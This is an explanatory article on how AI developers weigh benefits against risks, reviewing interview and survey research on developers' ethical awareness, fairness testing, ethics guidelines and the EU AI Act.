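# How AI developers weigh benefits against risks in practice

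## What developers weigh and how it is studied

AI developers decide what to build, which data to collect, which errors to accept and when to release the system. Each decision trades a benefit against some chance of harm. Since about 2019, researchers have studied how developers at companies make these choices, mostly by asking them.

One such choice was whether to store users' pictures in a tool that asks workers questions to find signs of human trafficking. Pictures would help staff tell apart workers with similar names, and frontline staff were in favour. The research team building the tool left pictures out because it judged the risk to the workers too great, according to a team member interviewed for Do-Ngoc and Carmel's *Beyond the principle-practice gap* (2026), a study of people who work on AI systems against trafficking.

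### Benefit, risk and trade-off

The benefit here is fewer mix-ups between people, but the risk is harder to define. *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the guide to managing AI risk from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how serious its consequences would be. A leak of the photographs might be improbable and still be a large risk if it let a violent employer find out who had asked for help. A trade-off is a choice in which gaining more of one good thing means accepting less of another, or more risk. The team faced a trade-off because photographs would have made identification more reliable but also increased exposure.

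Nothing in the team member's account suggests that anyone quantified the benefits or the risks. Doing so would have been difficult. NIST lists the lack of agreed ways to measure AI risk among the main obstacles to managing it.

Gains and harms also fall on different people. Staff would have had tidier records, and some workers would have benefited too, since a mix-up could send help to the wrong person. But if the pictures leaked, the workers might lose a great deal, while the staff would lose little. NIST uses "risk tolerance" for an organisation's readiness to bear risk in order to reach its goals, and "residual risk" for the risk that remains after the organisation has taken precautions. Residual risk falls on users and on other people affected by the system, including some who never use it. The people who set the tolerance are therefore often not the people who bear the residual risk,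 and talk of "the" balance between benefits and risks tends to hide this.

NIST does not tell organisations how much risk to tolerate. According to its *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), analysis can show that a trade-off exists and how large it is, but not how to resolve it, because that depends on the values at play.

### Who counts as a developer

A developer is anyone who designs, builds, tests or maintains an AI system as part of their work. Programmers are only part of this group. Baldwin, Ghanavati and Woersdoerfer (2025), in *Ethics Practices in AI Development*, surveyed 414 people in 43 countries, of whom 195 were software developers, architects or data scientists. The others were 76 managers, 54 requirements analysts (who specify what a system has to do), 29 quality and maintenance engineers, 26 researchers, 19 security and privacy specialists, 5 ethicists and legal staff, and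 10 people with other roles. About a quarter of the 414 had no experience of developing AI products, so the survey reached fewer than 414 developers.

Responsible AI work means the tasks developers do to find and reduce harms from a system, such as testing it for bias, protecting personal data and documenting what it cannot do. Leaving photographs out of a database also counts, even if no one lists it as a task.

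### The usual principles

Governments, professional bodies and companies have published many ethics guidelines for AI, meaning statements of principle about how to build and use it. Much of the common vocabulary comes from the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The expert group that wrote them called AI trustworthy if it is lawful, ethical and robust, and set out seven requirements:

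- **Human agency and oversight:** people can make informed decisions and keep proper control over the system.
- **Technical robustness and safety:** the system is accurate, reliable and secure, and has a fallback plan for when something goes wrong.
- **Privacy and data governance:** developers protect personal data, look after its quality and control who can use it.
- **Transparency:** people know that they are dealing with an AI system, what it can and cannot do, and how it reached a decision.
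- **Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness:** the system avoids unfair bias, and people can use it whatever their disabilities.
- **Societal and environmental well-being:** the system benefits people, including future generations, and does not damage the environment.
- **Accountability:** somebody answers for the system and its results, auditors can examine it, and people can seek redress.

The European Union later referred to this list in Recital 27 of the AI Act, its main law on AI. Legislators describe the seven principles there as non-binding. They explain six of them in a sentence each and name accountability without explaining it.

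NIST has a similar list for the United States, which it is now revising. According to the list, a trustworthy system works reliably and safely, withstands attacks and faults, protects privacy and limits harmful bias. People can also find out how it works, understand its results and hold someone accountable for them. Explainability has its own heading, but human oversight and the environment do not.

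AI guidelines largely agree on the main principles. Fjeld and colleagues compared 36 influential guideline documents in 2020, in a study summarised by Baldwin and colleagues. All 36 included fairness. Privacy and accountability each appeared in 97%, transparency and explainability in 94%, safety and security in 81%, professional responsibility in 78%, and human oversight and the promotion of human values in 69% each.

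Because agreement is so wide, a developer's support for privacy or fairness is weak evidence of what that developer will do. On the photograph question, the frontline staff could have appealed to accuracy and the developers to privacy, both of which are on the European list. Do-Ngoc and Carmel also found that people used the same words to mean different things. One interviewee, whose organisation ran a support chatbot, treated stored personal data as a danger to the user. Another, who worked in dark-web intelligence, thought of privacy mainly as a duty to keep collected data secure.

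### What each method can show

A semi-structured interview follows a prepared list of topics but lets the interviewer pursue what the person says. It is the best way to learn a team's reasons, including why it considered and dropped certain options. Do-Ngoc and Carmel held 14 individual interviews of 30 to 90 minutes each, because people may find it hard to discuss their reasoning in a group. The drawback is that only three of the 14 people were found by independent search, while six came through professional connections and five through referrals from other interviewees. Percentages based on such a sample would be unreliable, and Do-Ngoc and Carmel do not draw any from it.

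In a focus group, several people discuss a topic together while a researcher guides the conversation. The researcher can watch an engineer and a lawyer disagree about a rule and see who gives way, which is not possible when interviewing one person at a time. But a junior engineer may keep quiet with a manager in the room. Workshops add a task, such as trying out a draft checklist on a real product.

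Surveys reach more people and allow comparisons between roles or countries, but they mostly record how people see themselves. Baldwin and colleagues asked respondents to rate their familiarity with nine ethics principles on a five-point scale. The ratings show how familiar respondents felt with each principle, but not whether they could apply it to a dataset.

Recruitment is also a problem. Baldwin and colleagues recruited two thirds of their final sample through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Prolific could not select people by professional role, so the researchers selected by industry instead. They also excluded 24 respondents whose answers looked AI-generated, judging by length, vocabulary and sentence structure. A filter like this probably misses some AI-generated answers and may exclude some honest respondents.

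Experiments give the best evidence of cause and effect. A researcher could give a checklist to a randomly chosen half of a group of developers and compare what the two halves do. But a short exercise is less realistic than actual work, because it rarely involves a launch date or an impatient client.

Apart from experiments and direct observation, all these methods yield accounts of decisions, which may be incomplete. The researcher who described the photograph decision did so after the event. The stated reason may well be the true one, but cost, lack of time or a cautious legal office could also have influenced the decision, and an interview would not necessarily reveal this. The frontline staff might describe the decision differently. Do-Ngoc and Carmel acknowledge that they did not watch anyone develop or use a system, and that they interviewed no trafficking survivors or affected workers.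 Their study therefore cannot establish whether leaving out the photographs made anyone safer.

Even so, self-reports are hard to replace. If developers choose not to collect a photograph, that choice leaves no trace in the finished tool, so an auditor who inspects the tool would not know to ask about it. Do-Ngoc and Carmel make the same point about any data that developers deliberately decline to collect or link. Only the people who were there can report these choices. It seems sensible to give more weight to accounts of specific episodes than to general statements of concern, and more to admissions that embarrass the speaker than to claims that flatter the speaker's employer.

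### The evidence base

The broadest survey of this research is *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (August 2026), by Deng, Balayn and colleagues. It covers 161 peer-reviewed studies, published up to August 2025, of people who work on AI in industry. The team started from 45 papers they already knew, searched databases in computer science and other fields, and then followed citations in both directions until they found nothing new.

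Interviews were the most common method, used in 106 of the 161 studies, with 27 participants on average. Surveys were used in 28 studies and workshops in 26, and 18 of the workshop studies also included interviews. Only three studies used contextual inquiry, in which a researcher watches people work and asks questions as they go, and only two ran controlled experiments. The field therefore has a lot of testimony about what developers find difficult but very little experimental evidence on which remedies change their behaviour.

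The review by Deng and colleagues excluded studies that covered only public-sector developers or academic researchers, so a study solely of research-institute teams like the one that rejected the photographs would not have qualified. Participants come mainly from the United States and the United Kingdom, and just nine papers include anyone from Asia, which makes the review a poor guide to how developers in China or India weigh the same risks.

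The reviewers are also insiders, since five of the nine work at Microsoft Research and all nine have published papers that meet the review's criteria. One of them, Hanna Wallach, co-wrote the 2020 report on Fairlearn, a Microsoft toolkit for testing fairness, and the review counts the growing use of such toolkits as progress. This closeness has advantages, because outsiders struggle to get access to company staff. The overall verdict is also not especially favorable to companies. The review finds that awareness has grown and guidelines are more widely used, but time, staff and training remain short. Still, the review is partly a field's assessment of itself, and any flaws in the samples and methods of the studies it covers also affect its conclusions.

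Claims about change over time need particular care because the people being studied may also have changed. Deng and colleagues mostly compare papers from before about 2022 with later ones, which have different participants. Companies have meanwhile created more specialised responsible AI jobs. If researchers now recruit more people who hold these jobs, awareness will appear to rise even if ordinary engineers have not changed. Interviewing the same people again is a sounder design, as Vaast did with 26 people in 2020 and 2023.

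### Why the date of fieldwork matters

Many of the best-known interviews with developers predate OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022, including those in *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (Holstein and colleagues, 2019) and *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (Rakova and colleagues, 2021). Deng and colleagues found that most studies up to August 2025 dealt with predictive or other traditional systems, which typically produce a score or a label, such as a credit rating. A generative system produces text, images or code, and a team cannot list or test all its possible outputs in advance. Deng and colleagues consider it unclear whether the older findings apply to generative systems.

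The work has also changed. Many people are now downstream developers, who build products on models made by other organisations. Among the respondents with AI development experience whom Baldwin and colleagues surveyed in August and September 2024, about 43% used models through the interfaces of providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. These developers may have no say over the training data, so a 2019 interview about how teams choose it may describe a decision they never make. A study's publication date is a poor guide to the working conditions it describes. Do-Ngoc and Carmel released their paper in November 2026, nine months after finishing their interviews, which is quick by academic standards.

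Evidence is most limited for the companies that make frontier models, the general-purpose models that are among the most capable of their time. Deng and colleagues say researchers still need to study OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Much of the public record on how these companies decide consists of their own policies, test reports and announcements. These are also self-reports, and the companies write them knowing that customers, competitors and regulators will read them.

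## Recognising an ethical problem and finding help

A developer can only weigh a risk after noticing it. The team that left photographs out of its anti-trafficking tool first had to realise that an extra database field could endanger a worker. Many such choices look purely technical when developers make them.

### Technical choices that affect people

One developer interviewed for Griffin, Green and Welie's *The ethical wisdom of AI developers* (2024) had worked on a model that set how much a bank would lend to each credit card customer. The bank specialised in people who had never borrowed before, so there were no repayment records and the model used only demographic data. When the developer analysed the results, they found that the model set much lower amounts for women than for men. The developer told a manager, who replied, "Ah, it is what it is."

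A team could easily miss a gap like this if it thought of its task as making the model accurate. Accuracy is the share of all predictions that are right, so it can hide differences between groups. Suppose a simpler model approves or refuses loans for 1,000 men and 1,000 women and gets 100 cases wrong. It is 95% accurate whether the errors are evenly split or 90 of them concern women. Accuracy also counts all errors equally, although wrongly refusing a loan hurts the applicant and wrongly granting one mostly hurts the bank. Even a model that predicted every repayment correctly might lend less to women because women earn less on average. Whether the bank should accept that is an ethical question, and a team that discusses only accuracy may not raise it.

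Griffin and colleagues call the ability to recognise an ethical issue "ethical sensitivity". Without it, people do not apply moral reasoning to a decision. The interviewees very often regarded their choices as purely technical. One said that some developers were "completely blinded" by the belief that their models reproduced a truth already in the data. Another found the early papers on bias eye-opening, because until then "we were all just running data experiments".

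### Forty interviews in 2022

Griffin interviewed 40 developers for about 45 minutes each between February and October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. Sixteen worked in North America, nine in Europe, nine in Africa, four in Central and South America, and one each in Asia and the Australia-Pacific region. Twenty-two had a doctorate. To protect participants from their employers, Griffin promised anonymity, held most interviews outside working hours and agreed with them not to discuss specific projects or companies. These precautions probably made participants more candid, but outsiders cannot check their accounts as a result.

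Griffin asked whether participants knew about the ethics debates in their field, and the team sorted the answers into four levels:

- **No awareness (3 people):** one wanted to learn more, while the other two avoided the subject or preferred to concentrate on building AI.
- **Vague awareness (5):** they could name an issue such as bias, but knew little beyond what they had picked up from the news.
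- **Specific awareness (22):** they could name at least one issue and say something about why it mattered. Most talked about biased data, for example in facial recognition, mortgage lending or criminal justice.
- **Nuanced awareness (10):** they saw several sides of a debate. One discussed whether an algorithm should use personal data only for the user's benefit or also for the company's own analysis.

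So 32 of the 40 were at least reasonably well informed. But someone can know a lot about bias in facial recognition and still overlook it in their own product. The researchers also acknowledge that all participants had volunteered to talk about ethics, and volunteers probably know more about it than their colleagues do.

Griffin also asked whether participants had ever been unsure of the ethical thing to do while working with a dataset or model in the previous five years. Twenty-seven said yes, ten said no, and three were not asked. The ten may have had uncomplicated projects, but a developer who never notices ethical problems would also answer no, so having doubts is not in itself a bad sign.

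### Where developers turned for help

Most of these situations were dilemmas in which each option had some merit. One participant said that guidance used to discourage companies from collecting race data unless a product needed it, but now encourages them to check that their products work equally well for people of all races. A company without the data would have to infer each user's race, which raises its own ethical problems. This participant could consult in-house policy experts and challenge their advice, but people in a rush simply followed it, so a lot depended on the experts being good.

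A robotics researcher worried that their work would eventually put members of their own community out of work, but the only advice available was how to make a grant proposal sound positive.

Griffin asked those who had been unsure where they had sought help, and asked the others where they would go in such a case:

| Source of help | Participants |
|---|---|
| Colleagues or other team members | 15 |
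| Managers | 11 |
| Nowhere to go | 9 |
| Friends and family | 5 |
| Internal or external experts | 4 |
| Mentors | 3 |
| Social media | 3 |
| The community affected by the system | 1 |
| An ethics code | 0 |

These numbers include both real and imagined cases, and most people gave more than one answer, so the numbers don't show how many of the 27 got help. The count for ethics codes is zero because nobody mentioned one when asked where they would turn, though some may have read one.

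Colleagues are an obvious first choice because they know the system and are easy to reach, but they tend to have the same training and perhaps the same blind spots. Griffin et al. conclude that skilled ethical help is rare among developers. This is plausible given how little training their participants had, but they did not assess the quality of any advice.

Only one person would have asked the people affected, which may matter more. A 2022 survey by Jakesch and colleagues, which Deng and colleagues summarise, found that a representative sample of the US public gave more priority to transparency, accountability and privacy than AI practitioners did. A developer who consults only other developers may therefore misjudge what users care about.

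By contrast, four participants were sure of the right course, but something stopped them from taking it. One was the developer of the credit model. Another, a data scientist, said that the company had put its deadline and its promises to customers first. This person feared being sued for talking to the press, and feared ridicule or dismissal for going to senior managers. A third said that it is hard to raise an ethical question without proof, which is hard to get because the company controls access to the product. All three left their team or their employer. The fourth stayed, having resolved other issues well with the same team, but believed that whistleblowers are blacklisted. When people leave for such reasons, the project loses someone who had noticed the problem, and the remaining developers have one fewer colleague to ask.

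### Training and barriers

Few participants had learned much about ethics in their training. Twelve had covered it at university, but only one had taken a course devoted to it. The rest had covered compliance topics such as research ethics, data security and privacy. Sixteen had received training at work, which was also limited to research integrity and compliance with rules on data. Eight had educated themselves, usually by reading or by joining discussions at conferences, and eleven had no ethics training. Eight participants gave more than one answer, and one was not asked the question.

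A course on data security would have done little to help the developer of the credit model, because the problem there was unequal lending. All 38 participants whom Griffin asked thought developers should have some exposure to ethics, but they generally wanted it as part of their daily work, not as a separate course.

Griffin did not ask about barriers, but participants often brought them up. They most often mentioned incentives that favour profit and reputation, and some mentioned pressure to launch quickly. Others said that technical work took all their attention. One said it is hard to apply ethics "when you're struggling for six hours" to get a software package running. *Excuses, excuses*, a later article on the professional identity of AI developers, puts much of the blame on the market. It argues that developers are central to the business of AI but marginal as moral agents, and that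 their working environments allow them not to think about their own responsibilities.

Griffin and colleagues also count a kind of optimism as a barrier. One participant described developers who ask whether it is ethical to hold a model back when it could be out in the world saving lives. These developers have considered the ethical question, though they may have answered it wrongly. If a medical model would save lives, delaying it means some people die who could have been saved, and the team has to weigh those deaths against the harm an untested model could do. The argument becomes a barrier when people use it to avoid finding out how many lives the model would save or how much harm it could do.

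### How awareness has changed

Griffin's interviews cover only a few months of 2022. The main evidence of change over time is the review by Deng and colleagues. They define awareness as recognising that responsible AI exists and matters to the organisation, knowledge as the skills needed to deal with a problem, and attitudes as how much people value responsible AI when it competes with speed or accuracy.

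In many studies published between 2019 and 2022, developers had not thought of fairness or explainability as relevant to their work before they took part. Some believed their work raised no such issues. Privacy was the main exception, because of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and a similar law in California, but developers usually saw it as a concern for software in general. In more recent studies, participants are better able to explain why responsible AI matters, even if it is not part of their job. In a 2024 survey by Oldfield, for instance, a larger share of respondents considered fairness important than in a survey by Holstein and colleagues five years earlier. The two surveys differed in design and sample, so some of the increase may not be real.

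Griffin's results do not fit this timeline very well, because 32 of the 40 participants could already discuss a specific issue in 2022. Awareness may have risen earlier than the publication dates suggest. Or Griffin's volunteers may have been more aware than their peers, in which case the same could be true of volunteers in the more recent studies.

Repeat interviews avoid part of this difficulty. *Experiencing and Addressing the Moral Ambivalence of Developing Digital Technology* (Vaast, 2025) drew on 55 interviews with AI developers in 2020 and 43 in 2023. According to Deng and colleagues, the second round returned to the same 26 practitioners. These practitioners saw a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important, whatever their own experience of responsible AI work.

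This is the best evidence that awareness rose. But the participants were three years further into their careers, ChatGPT had come out since the first interview, and that interview may have made them more attentive to ethics. They were also describing a change in the people and companies around them, not in their own decisions. Vaast stresses that developers often face reasonable arguments for opposite courses of action. Greater awareness does not resolve these conflicts, though it may mean that developers see more of them.

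### Differences between countries

How developers learn about responsible AI seems to vary by country. In the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, people in the United States and the United Kingdom often first encountered it through company policies and public debate. Practitioners in continental Europe showed consistently higher awareness and often attributed it to EU law, especially the GDPR. In Australia, the government's AI ethics principles had a similar effect. Local traditions, such as works councils in Germany and user involvement in design in Norway, also contribute.

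In the survey by Baldwin and colleagues, however, respondents from the EU, the UK and the rest of the European Economic Area reported less familiarity than North Americans with most ethics principles and government initiatives. The exceptions were data protection, the right to privacy and the EU's AI Act. This result is easier to reconcile with the review if law mainly draws attention to the subjects it regulates, since much of the European awareness in the review concerns privacy and security. Europeans may also rate their own knowledge more modestly.

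Privacy came first in all four surveys in the review that compared how practitioners rank responsible AI concerns, while the rankings of fairness and transparency varied. Regulation can get developers to notice an issue, but one of Griffin's participants suggested it can also give them a reason to stop looking: people asked only whether they were complying with the relevant law, and after that "it's a mad race".

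There is less evidence from Asia, and it is harder to interpret. Several studies found that technically trained practitioners were enthusiastic about progress and played down responsible AI. In a 2023 comparison by Di, US practitioners worried that big data would reinforce racial and gender inequality, while Chinese practitioners expected it to narrow income gaps between regions. Deng and colleagues treat the Chinese answers as a sign of low awareness. But these practitioners did see that the technology would affect people, and they expected the effects to be good. A measure that counts only worries as awareness will underrate the awareness of people who have considered the effects and are optimistic.

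Awareness also varies within companies. Baldwin and colleagues found that product managers, requirements analysts and researchers reported more familiarity with most principles than software testers and security or privacy specialists did. This is worrying because testers are often the last people to examine a system before its release.

### Better decisions or a better vocabulary

Some studies suggest that developers have changed what they do as well as what they say. In the early studies, many participants had never tested a system for fairness, and those who had done so often acted only after a public complaint or a chance discovery. Since 2023, researchers have described teams with their own procedures for fairness testing and developers who test habitually. Such procedures take time and money, so they are better evidence of change than a statement of concern. However, some of this evidence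 comes from fairness specialists, whose habits may not have spread to other developers.

Developers have become more aware of ethical problems without learning enough about how to handle them. More than 120 of the 161 papers found that even people responsible for this work often lacked the expertise for it. In a 2022 study, participants who were worried about bias between the sexes tried to fix it by deleting the field that recorded a person's sex. This usually fails, because other data, such as occupation, can still reveal a person's sex. Without the field, the team also can't check whether men and women get different results. In another study, many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then used the ones they had picked to argue that their model was fair.

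More recent interviews support this. Balayn and Gadiraju (2025), in *Harmful Impacts of ML*, spoke to 30 developers with varying experience and found misconceptions about harms, questionable ways of dealing with those harms, and no common standard. The study shows that developers who can talk about harm still make such mistakes, but it cannot show how common the mistakes are because the participants were chosen for being easy to reach.

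Developers seem to have gained more than vocabulary, because some teams now run tests they did not run before. It is much less certain that their decisions have improved. To find out, researchers could give developers a realistic dataset with a hidden flaw and record who notices it, what they do about it and whether the fix works. However, noticing a problem is not always the obstacle, since the developer of the credit model had already found the lending gap and reported it.

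## Using published ethics guidelines

A published guideline could give developers some of the advice they otherwise get from colleagues. Yet none of the 40 developers Griffin interviewed named an ethics code when asked where they would turn. One likely reason is that turning a principle into a decision takes a lot of work. Fairness is a good example, because all 36 documents that Fjeld and colleagues compared include it and a team can measure it.

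### Turning fairness into a test

Suppose a bank's developers have built a model that approves or refuses loans, and they want to follow the EU's 2019 guidelines, which call for AI systems to avoid unfair bias. The guidelines help a little. The developers learn that an accurate model can still treat people badly, and they have an official document to show a manager when they ask for time to run checks. The guidelines also include a list of questions, such as whether the team has defined fairness and chosen a way to measure it. But the team has to answer these questions itself, by deciding which groups to compare, which measure to use, how large a gap to tolerate and who signs off on the result.

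The obvious comparisons are between men and women and between age groups. The team could also look at combinations, such as women over 60, but small groups give unreliable results. If the model approves 57% of 1,000 women, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points. For 40 women over 60, it is about 15 points, so chance could produce a large gap or hide a real one. The bank may not have demographic data at all, since lenders face restrictions on collecting and using it, as Deng and colleagues note.

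The choice of measure can decide whether the model passes. Imagine these results:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Applicants who would repay | 800 | 600 |
| Approved, would repay | 720 | 540 |
| Approved, would not repay | 30 | 30 |
| All approved | 750 | 570 |

The equal opportunity measure compares approval rates among people who would repay. The bank's model approves 90% of these women and 90% of these men, so it passes. Disparate impact compares approval rates among all applicants, which are 57% for women and 75% for men, a ratio of 0.76. The model would fail this measure if the bank applied to lending a rule of thumb that US agencies adopted for hiring in 1978, under which a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact.

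The team could therefore call the same model fair or unfair. Equal opportunity is also harder to calculate, because a bank never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. According to Deng and colleagues, interview studies from 2021 to 2025 found that developers who wanted to use fairness toolkits often did not understand the difference between these two measures.

The guidelines contain no figure for a tolerable gap, and the 0.8 rule comes from another field. In practice, people with financial targets may make the decision. *Trust and Transparency in AI* (McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues, 2025), published in *AI & Society*, draws on interviews with 15 industry professionals in Ireland and the UK. One of them, a senior data analyst, said that teams in sectors such as finance and insurance have to trade profit against bias, usually when choosing which data the model may use.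 According to the analyst, senior leaders then choose from the options analysts present, based mainly on profit.

It is often unclear who should sign off. Baldwin and colleagues surveyed about 60 managers on who was responsible for making sure that people followed AI ethics principles, allowing more than one answer. About 64% named the development team, 64% upper management, 43% the legal and compliance team, and 43% an ethics committee. Shared responsibility can work, but it lets each party assume that another has done the check. Ten of the 15 people McCormack and colleagues interviewed saw a need for clearer lines of responsibility. Some said that departments did not want responsibility for compliance and thought another department should do it.

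### An experiment with a code of ethics

Even if a code leaves these details open, reading it might make developers more careful. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested this in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* with the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body for computing.

The participants were 63 students from a third-year software engineering course and 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years' experience. Each participant read that they had just joined a fictional company as lead developer. The researchers then randomly assigned them to two groups. The first group, of 29 students and 49 professionals, read that the ACM code was central to the company's culture. They saw a short version of the code and could open the full text. The control group, of 34 students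 and 56 professionals, read only that the company had strong ethical standards.

Everyone then read 11 short scenarios in random order and, for each, chose one of two actions or said they were unsure. Seven scenarios came from dilemmas that developers had posted in an online forum, and four came from an earlier study of business students. In one scenario, the developer could copy data to a personal hard drive to keep working at home or stay late at the office.

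The ethics code made no statistically significant difference in any scenario, for students or professionals. In the hard-drive scenario, 84% of the professionals in each group chose to stay late. Another scenario resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company programmed diesel cars to pollute less during official tests. Of the professionals who had seen the code, 21 of 49 were willing to write software to evade a test, compared with 21 of 56 in the control group. The researchers repeated the analysis without the two students who had neither opened the full code nor spent 30 seconds on the background page, and still found no difference.

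This is good evidence that a general code does not have a large effect, but the study could have missed a small one. With groups of 49 and 56 professionals, it had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the code changed the answers of roughly 27 people in 100. The true threshold is higher because the study corrected for running 11 tests. The control group's instructions may also have narrowed the difference, since they described a company with "strong ethical standards", which already suggests how a new employee should behave. In other occupations, several studies found fewer unethical decisions when people had a code, while others found no effect.

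The experiment is less informative about AI work today because its scenarios concerned software in general, and the researchers ran it years before developers began building on large language models. Each scenario also gave participants a ready-made dilemma, so they did not have to notice that a technical choice affected people. Noticing this is often the hardest step, and a good guideline might help with it. Participants saw the code once, and nobody at the fictional company would check whether they had followed it, so the experiment did not test what happens when a company refuses to release a product until someone has completed a checklist. The result mainly suggests that employers should not expect much from circulating a general code.

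McNamara and colleagues also tested whether people who knew about a real scandal decided differently. None of the 19 students who mentioned after answering that they had recognised the Volkswagen story had agreed to write the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44. The researchers suggest that connecting decisions to well-known scandals may work better than a code of ethics. This is plausible, but they did not randomly assign students to know the story. Students who follow such news may already care more about ethics, and those who had refused may have been more inclined to mention the scandal.

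### What developers know and what they do

Later surveys have asked about AI specifically. Among the 307 people with AI development experience in the survey by Baldwin and colleagues, 92% were at least somewhat familiar with data protection and privacy as an ethics principle. The least familiar principle was democracy and the rule of law, at 76%. Fewer people, about 60% in each case, were at least somewhat familiar with laws and official frameworks such as the EU's AI Act and NIST's guide to managing AI risk.

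In the survey, managers were ahead of security specialists, and North Americans were mostly ahead of Europeans. These differences are more reliable for laws and frameworks than for principles. For principles, the differences between roles could easily be due to chance, and the differences between regions disappear once the researchers correct for the number of tests they ran.

Overall, 68% of respondents said they considered ethics principles always or often. Respondents' roles accounted for about 16% of the variation in how often they said they considered ethics at work, but only about 3% of the variation in their familiarity with the principles. Whether ethics is part of someone's job may matter most.

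Respondents who said they knew more about laws and frameworks also reported considering ethics more often. Baldwin and colleagues conclude that such knowledge drives ethical practice, but the survey cannot establish this. An employee who handles compliance, for example, will learn the rules because of the job. Both measures were also self-ratings, and people who overrated themselves on one probably did so on the other.

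Questions about specific activities are more revealing. Of 60 managers, 36 said their company was implementing ethics guidelines and 31 said it regularly audited its AI systems for compliance with ethics principles. Eight of 34 requirements analysts rarely or never included ethics in the documents that specify what a system must do. If those documents leave out fairness, testers have no fairness requirement to check the system against.

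Baldassarre, Gigante and colleagues (2024), in *Trustworthy AI in practice*, asked 34 participants what happened after a team had found a problem. Of these, 23 completed a survey and 11 gave interviews based on the same questions. Twelve of the 34 said their team had dealt with the problem, five said a third party had, and 17 said nobody had fixed it.

Only 12 people answered the question about what had prevented a fix. Seven said it would have taken too long, and six said it would probably have made the system perform worse. None said that nobody had any idea how to solve the problem. This seems to conflict with the many studies in which developers lacked expertise, but developers who lack expertise can still have ideas that aren't good, as did those who deleted the field recording a person's sex.

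The researchers recruited through their own contacts and looked for people who already knew something about trustworthy AI, so the sample is small and probably better informed than most developers. If these teams did not address half of the known problems, other teams may well do worse. But participants may have thought first of the problems that still bothered them.

Fairness was the principle participants had encountered least. Of the 34, 13 had dealt with it in a project, compared with 20 for privacy. Baldassarre and colleagues think this is because privacy law is clearer. Some teams may also have had fairness problems that they did not recognise.

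Most participants had worked on these principles during design and development, but few had done so while setting requirements or deploying the system. When asked what would help them deal with problems, they rated a tool for monitoring a model after release highest, followed by best practices for each stage of development, help with preparing data, and a reference book that matches problems with solutions.

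### Making guidelines usable

In more than 100 of the 161 papers that Deng and colleagues reviewed, researchers found that guidelines, tools and policies for responsible AI were too abstract to apply to real development work. In a 2024 survey of more than 1,000 senior executives in the United States and Europe, Bughin found that companies struggled to apply guidelines from large technology firms, largely because the guidelines did not correspond to particular stages of development.

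Engineers were already making the same complaint in September 2020, at an online event held by the Association of Nordic Engineers and several partners. *Addressing Ethical Dilemmas in AI*, the resulting report by the association and Irina Shklovski's team at the University of Copenhagen, found that engineers lacked proven ways to translate principles into engineering terms and to put them into practice, and that it was unclear who would be responsible for the result.

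However, companies now use such documents more than they used to. In early studies, many participants had never heard of the tools researchers showed them. Since 2023, studies have described companies that require compliance checklists and internal audits. More teams also write model cards, which summarise what a model is for and how well it performs, and datasheets, which describe where a dataset came from. Some practitioners' performance targets now include good documentation.

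Developers can use ethics guidelines more and still complain about them, because teams often have to rewrite a document before they can use it. Earlier research found that developers rarely used fairness checklists in their daily work. In a 2024 study by Madaio and colleagues, data scientists and product managers did use them, but only after they had changed the abstract items themselves and built them into their existing tools.

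Neither side of this comparison measures how many developers are affected. Researchers who ask about obstacles will hear about them, so a complaint found in 100 papers may be less common among developers than it sounds. Much of the evidence of wider use comes from people in responsible AI jobs or from companies willing to give researchers access, and these are the most likely to use such documents.

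A guideline is easier to use when it fits a particular field. Lending has its own legal definitions of discrimination, while hospitals worry about which patients a system prioritizes. A chatbot team may need to examine whole conversations for a manipulative or inappropriate tone, since it has no approval rates to compare.

A guideline is also more useful if it applies to a specific stage of work. According to Deng and colleagues, existing tools and processes focus on a model's outputs and offer little support for earlier steps, such as labelling data or defining the problem. If a team discovers a gap only when it tests the outputs, it may have to redo months of work to remove it.

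Finally, somebody has to be responsible for following the guideline. Several studies found that nobody clearly owned the documentation, which is hard to keep up to date when a model changes quickly. The bank's developers could replace "avoid unfair bias" with a rule like this: before each release, the credit-risk analyst compares men's and women's approval rates, and if the women's rate is below 80% of the men's, the head of lending must decide in writing whether to go ahead. The analyst would know what to do, and an auditor could check whether they had done it.

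An analyst who follows such a precise rule will not discover that the model disadvantages older applicants, and the rule is useless for the bank's customer service chatbot. The general principle is still valuable because it gives people a reason to ask what the rule doesn't cover. Companies probably need both, and someone to revise the rule when the product changes.

Researchers have offered relatively little specific guidance. Only 19 of the 161 papers proposed something new for a particular application, field or stage of development. In one, from 2024, Bogucka and colleagues worked with developers and compliance specialists to design a template for assessing a system's impact. Participants praised it for meeting the requirements of the AI Act while fitting their existing work. Their praise is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the template prevents harm.

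### Binding rules and form-filling

Unlike a guideline, the EU's AI Act is a law, and companies face penalties if they ignore it. It entered into force in August 2024 and has applied in stages since February 2025. Its rules for high-risk systems require companies to manage risks, maintain the quality of their data, and make systems accurate, robust and secure. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus has postponed these rules from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, as The National Law Review (July 2026) reported in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force". The 2027 date covers listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and the 2028 date covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Most evidence about the Act's effect on developers therefore concerns how they are preparing for it.

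Law does seem to get developers' attention. In the study by Baldassarre and colleagues, the most common reason for caring about trustworthy AI was wanting to avoid breaking the law, which 27 of 34 participants gave. In the survey by Baldwin and colleagues, privacy, the principle with the most established legislation, was both the best known and the one developers most often considered in their work. Legal duties also give developers an argument when they ask for money and staff.

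Many developers welcome regulation. About two thirds of the respondents in Baldwin and colleagues' study expected it to have a positive effect on technology in their field, and about 10% expected a negative one. A quarter said it had a negative effect on their own work, often because they feared slower innovation or higher costs.

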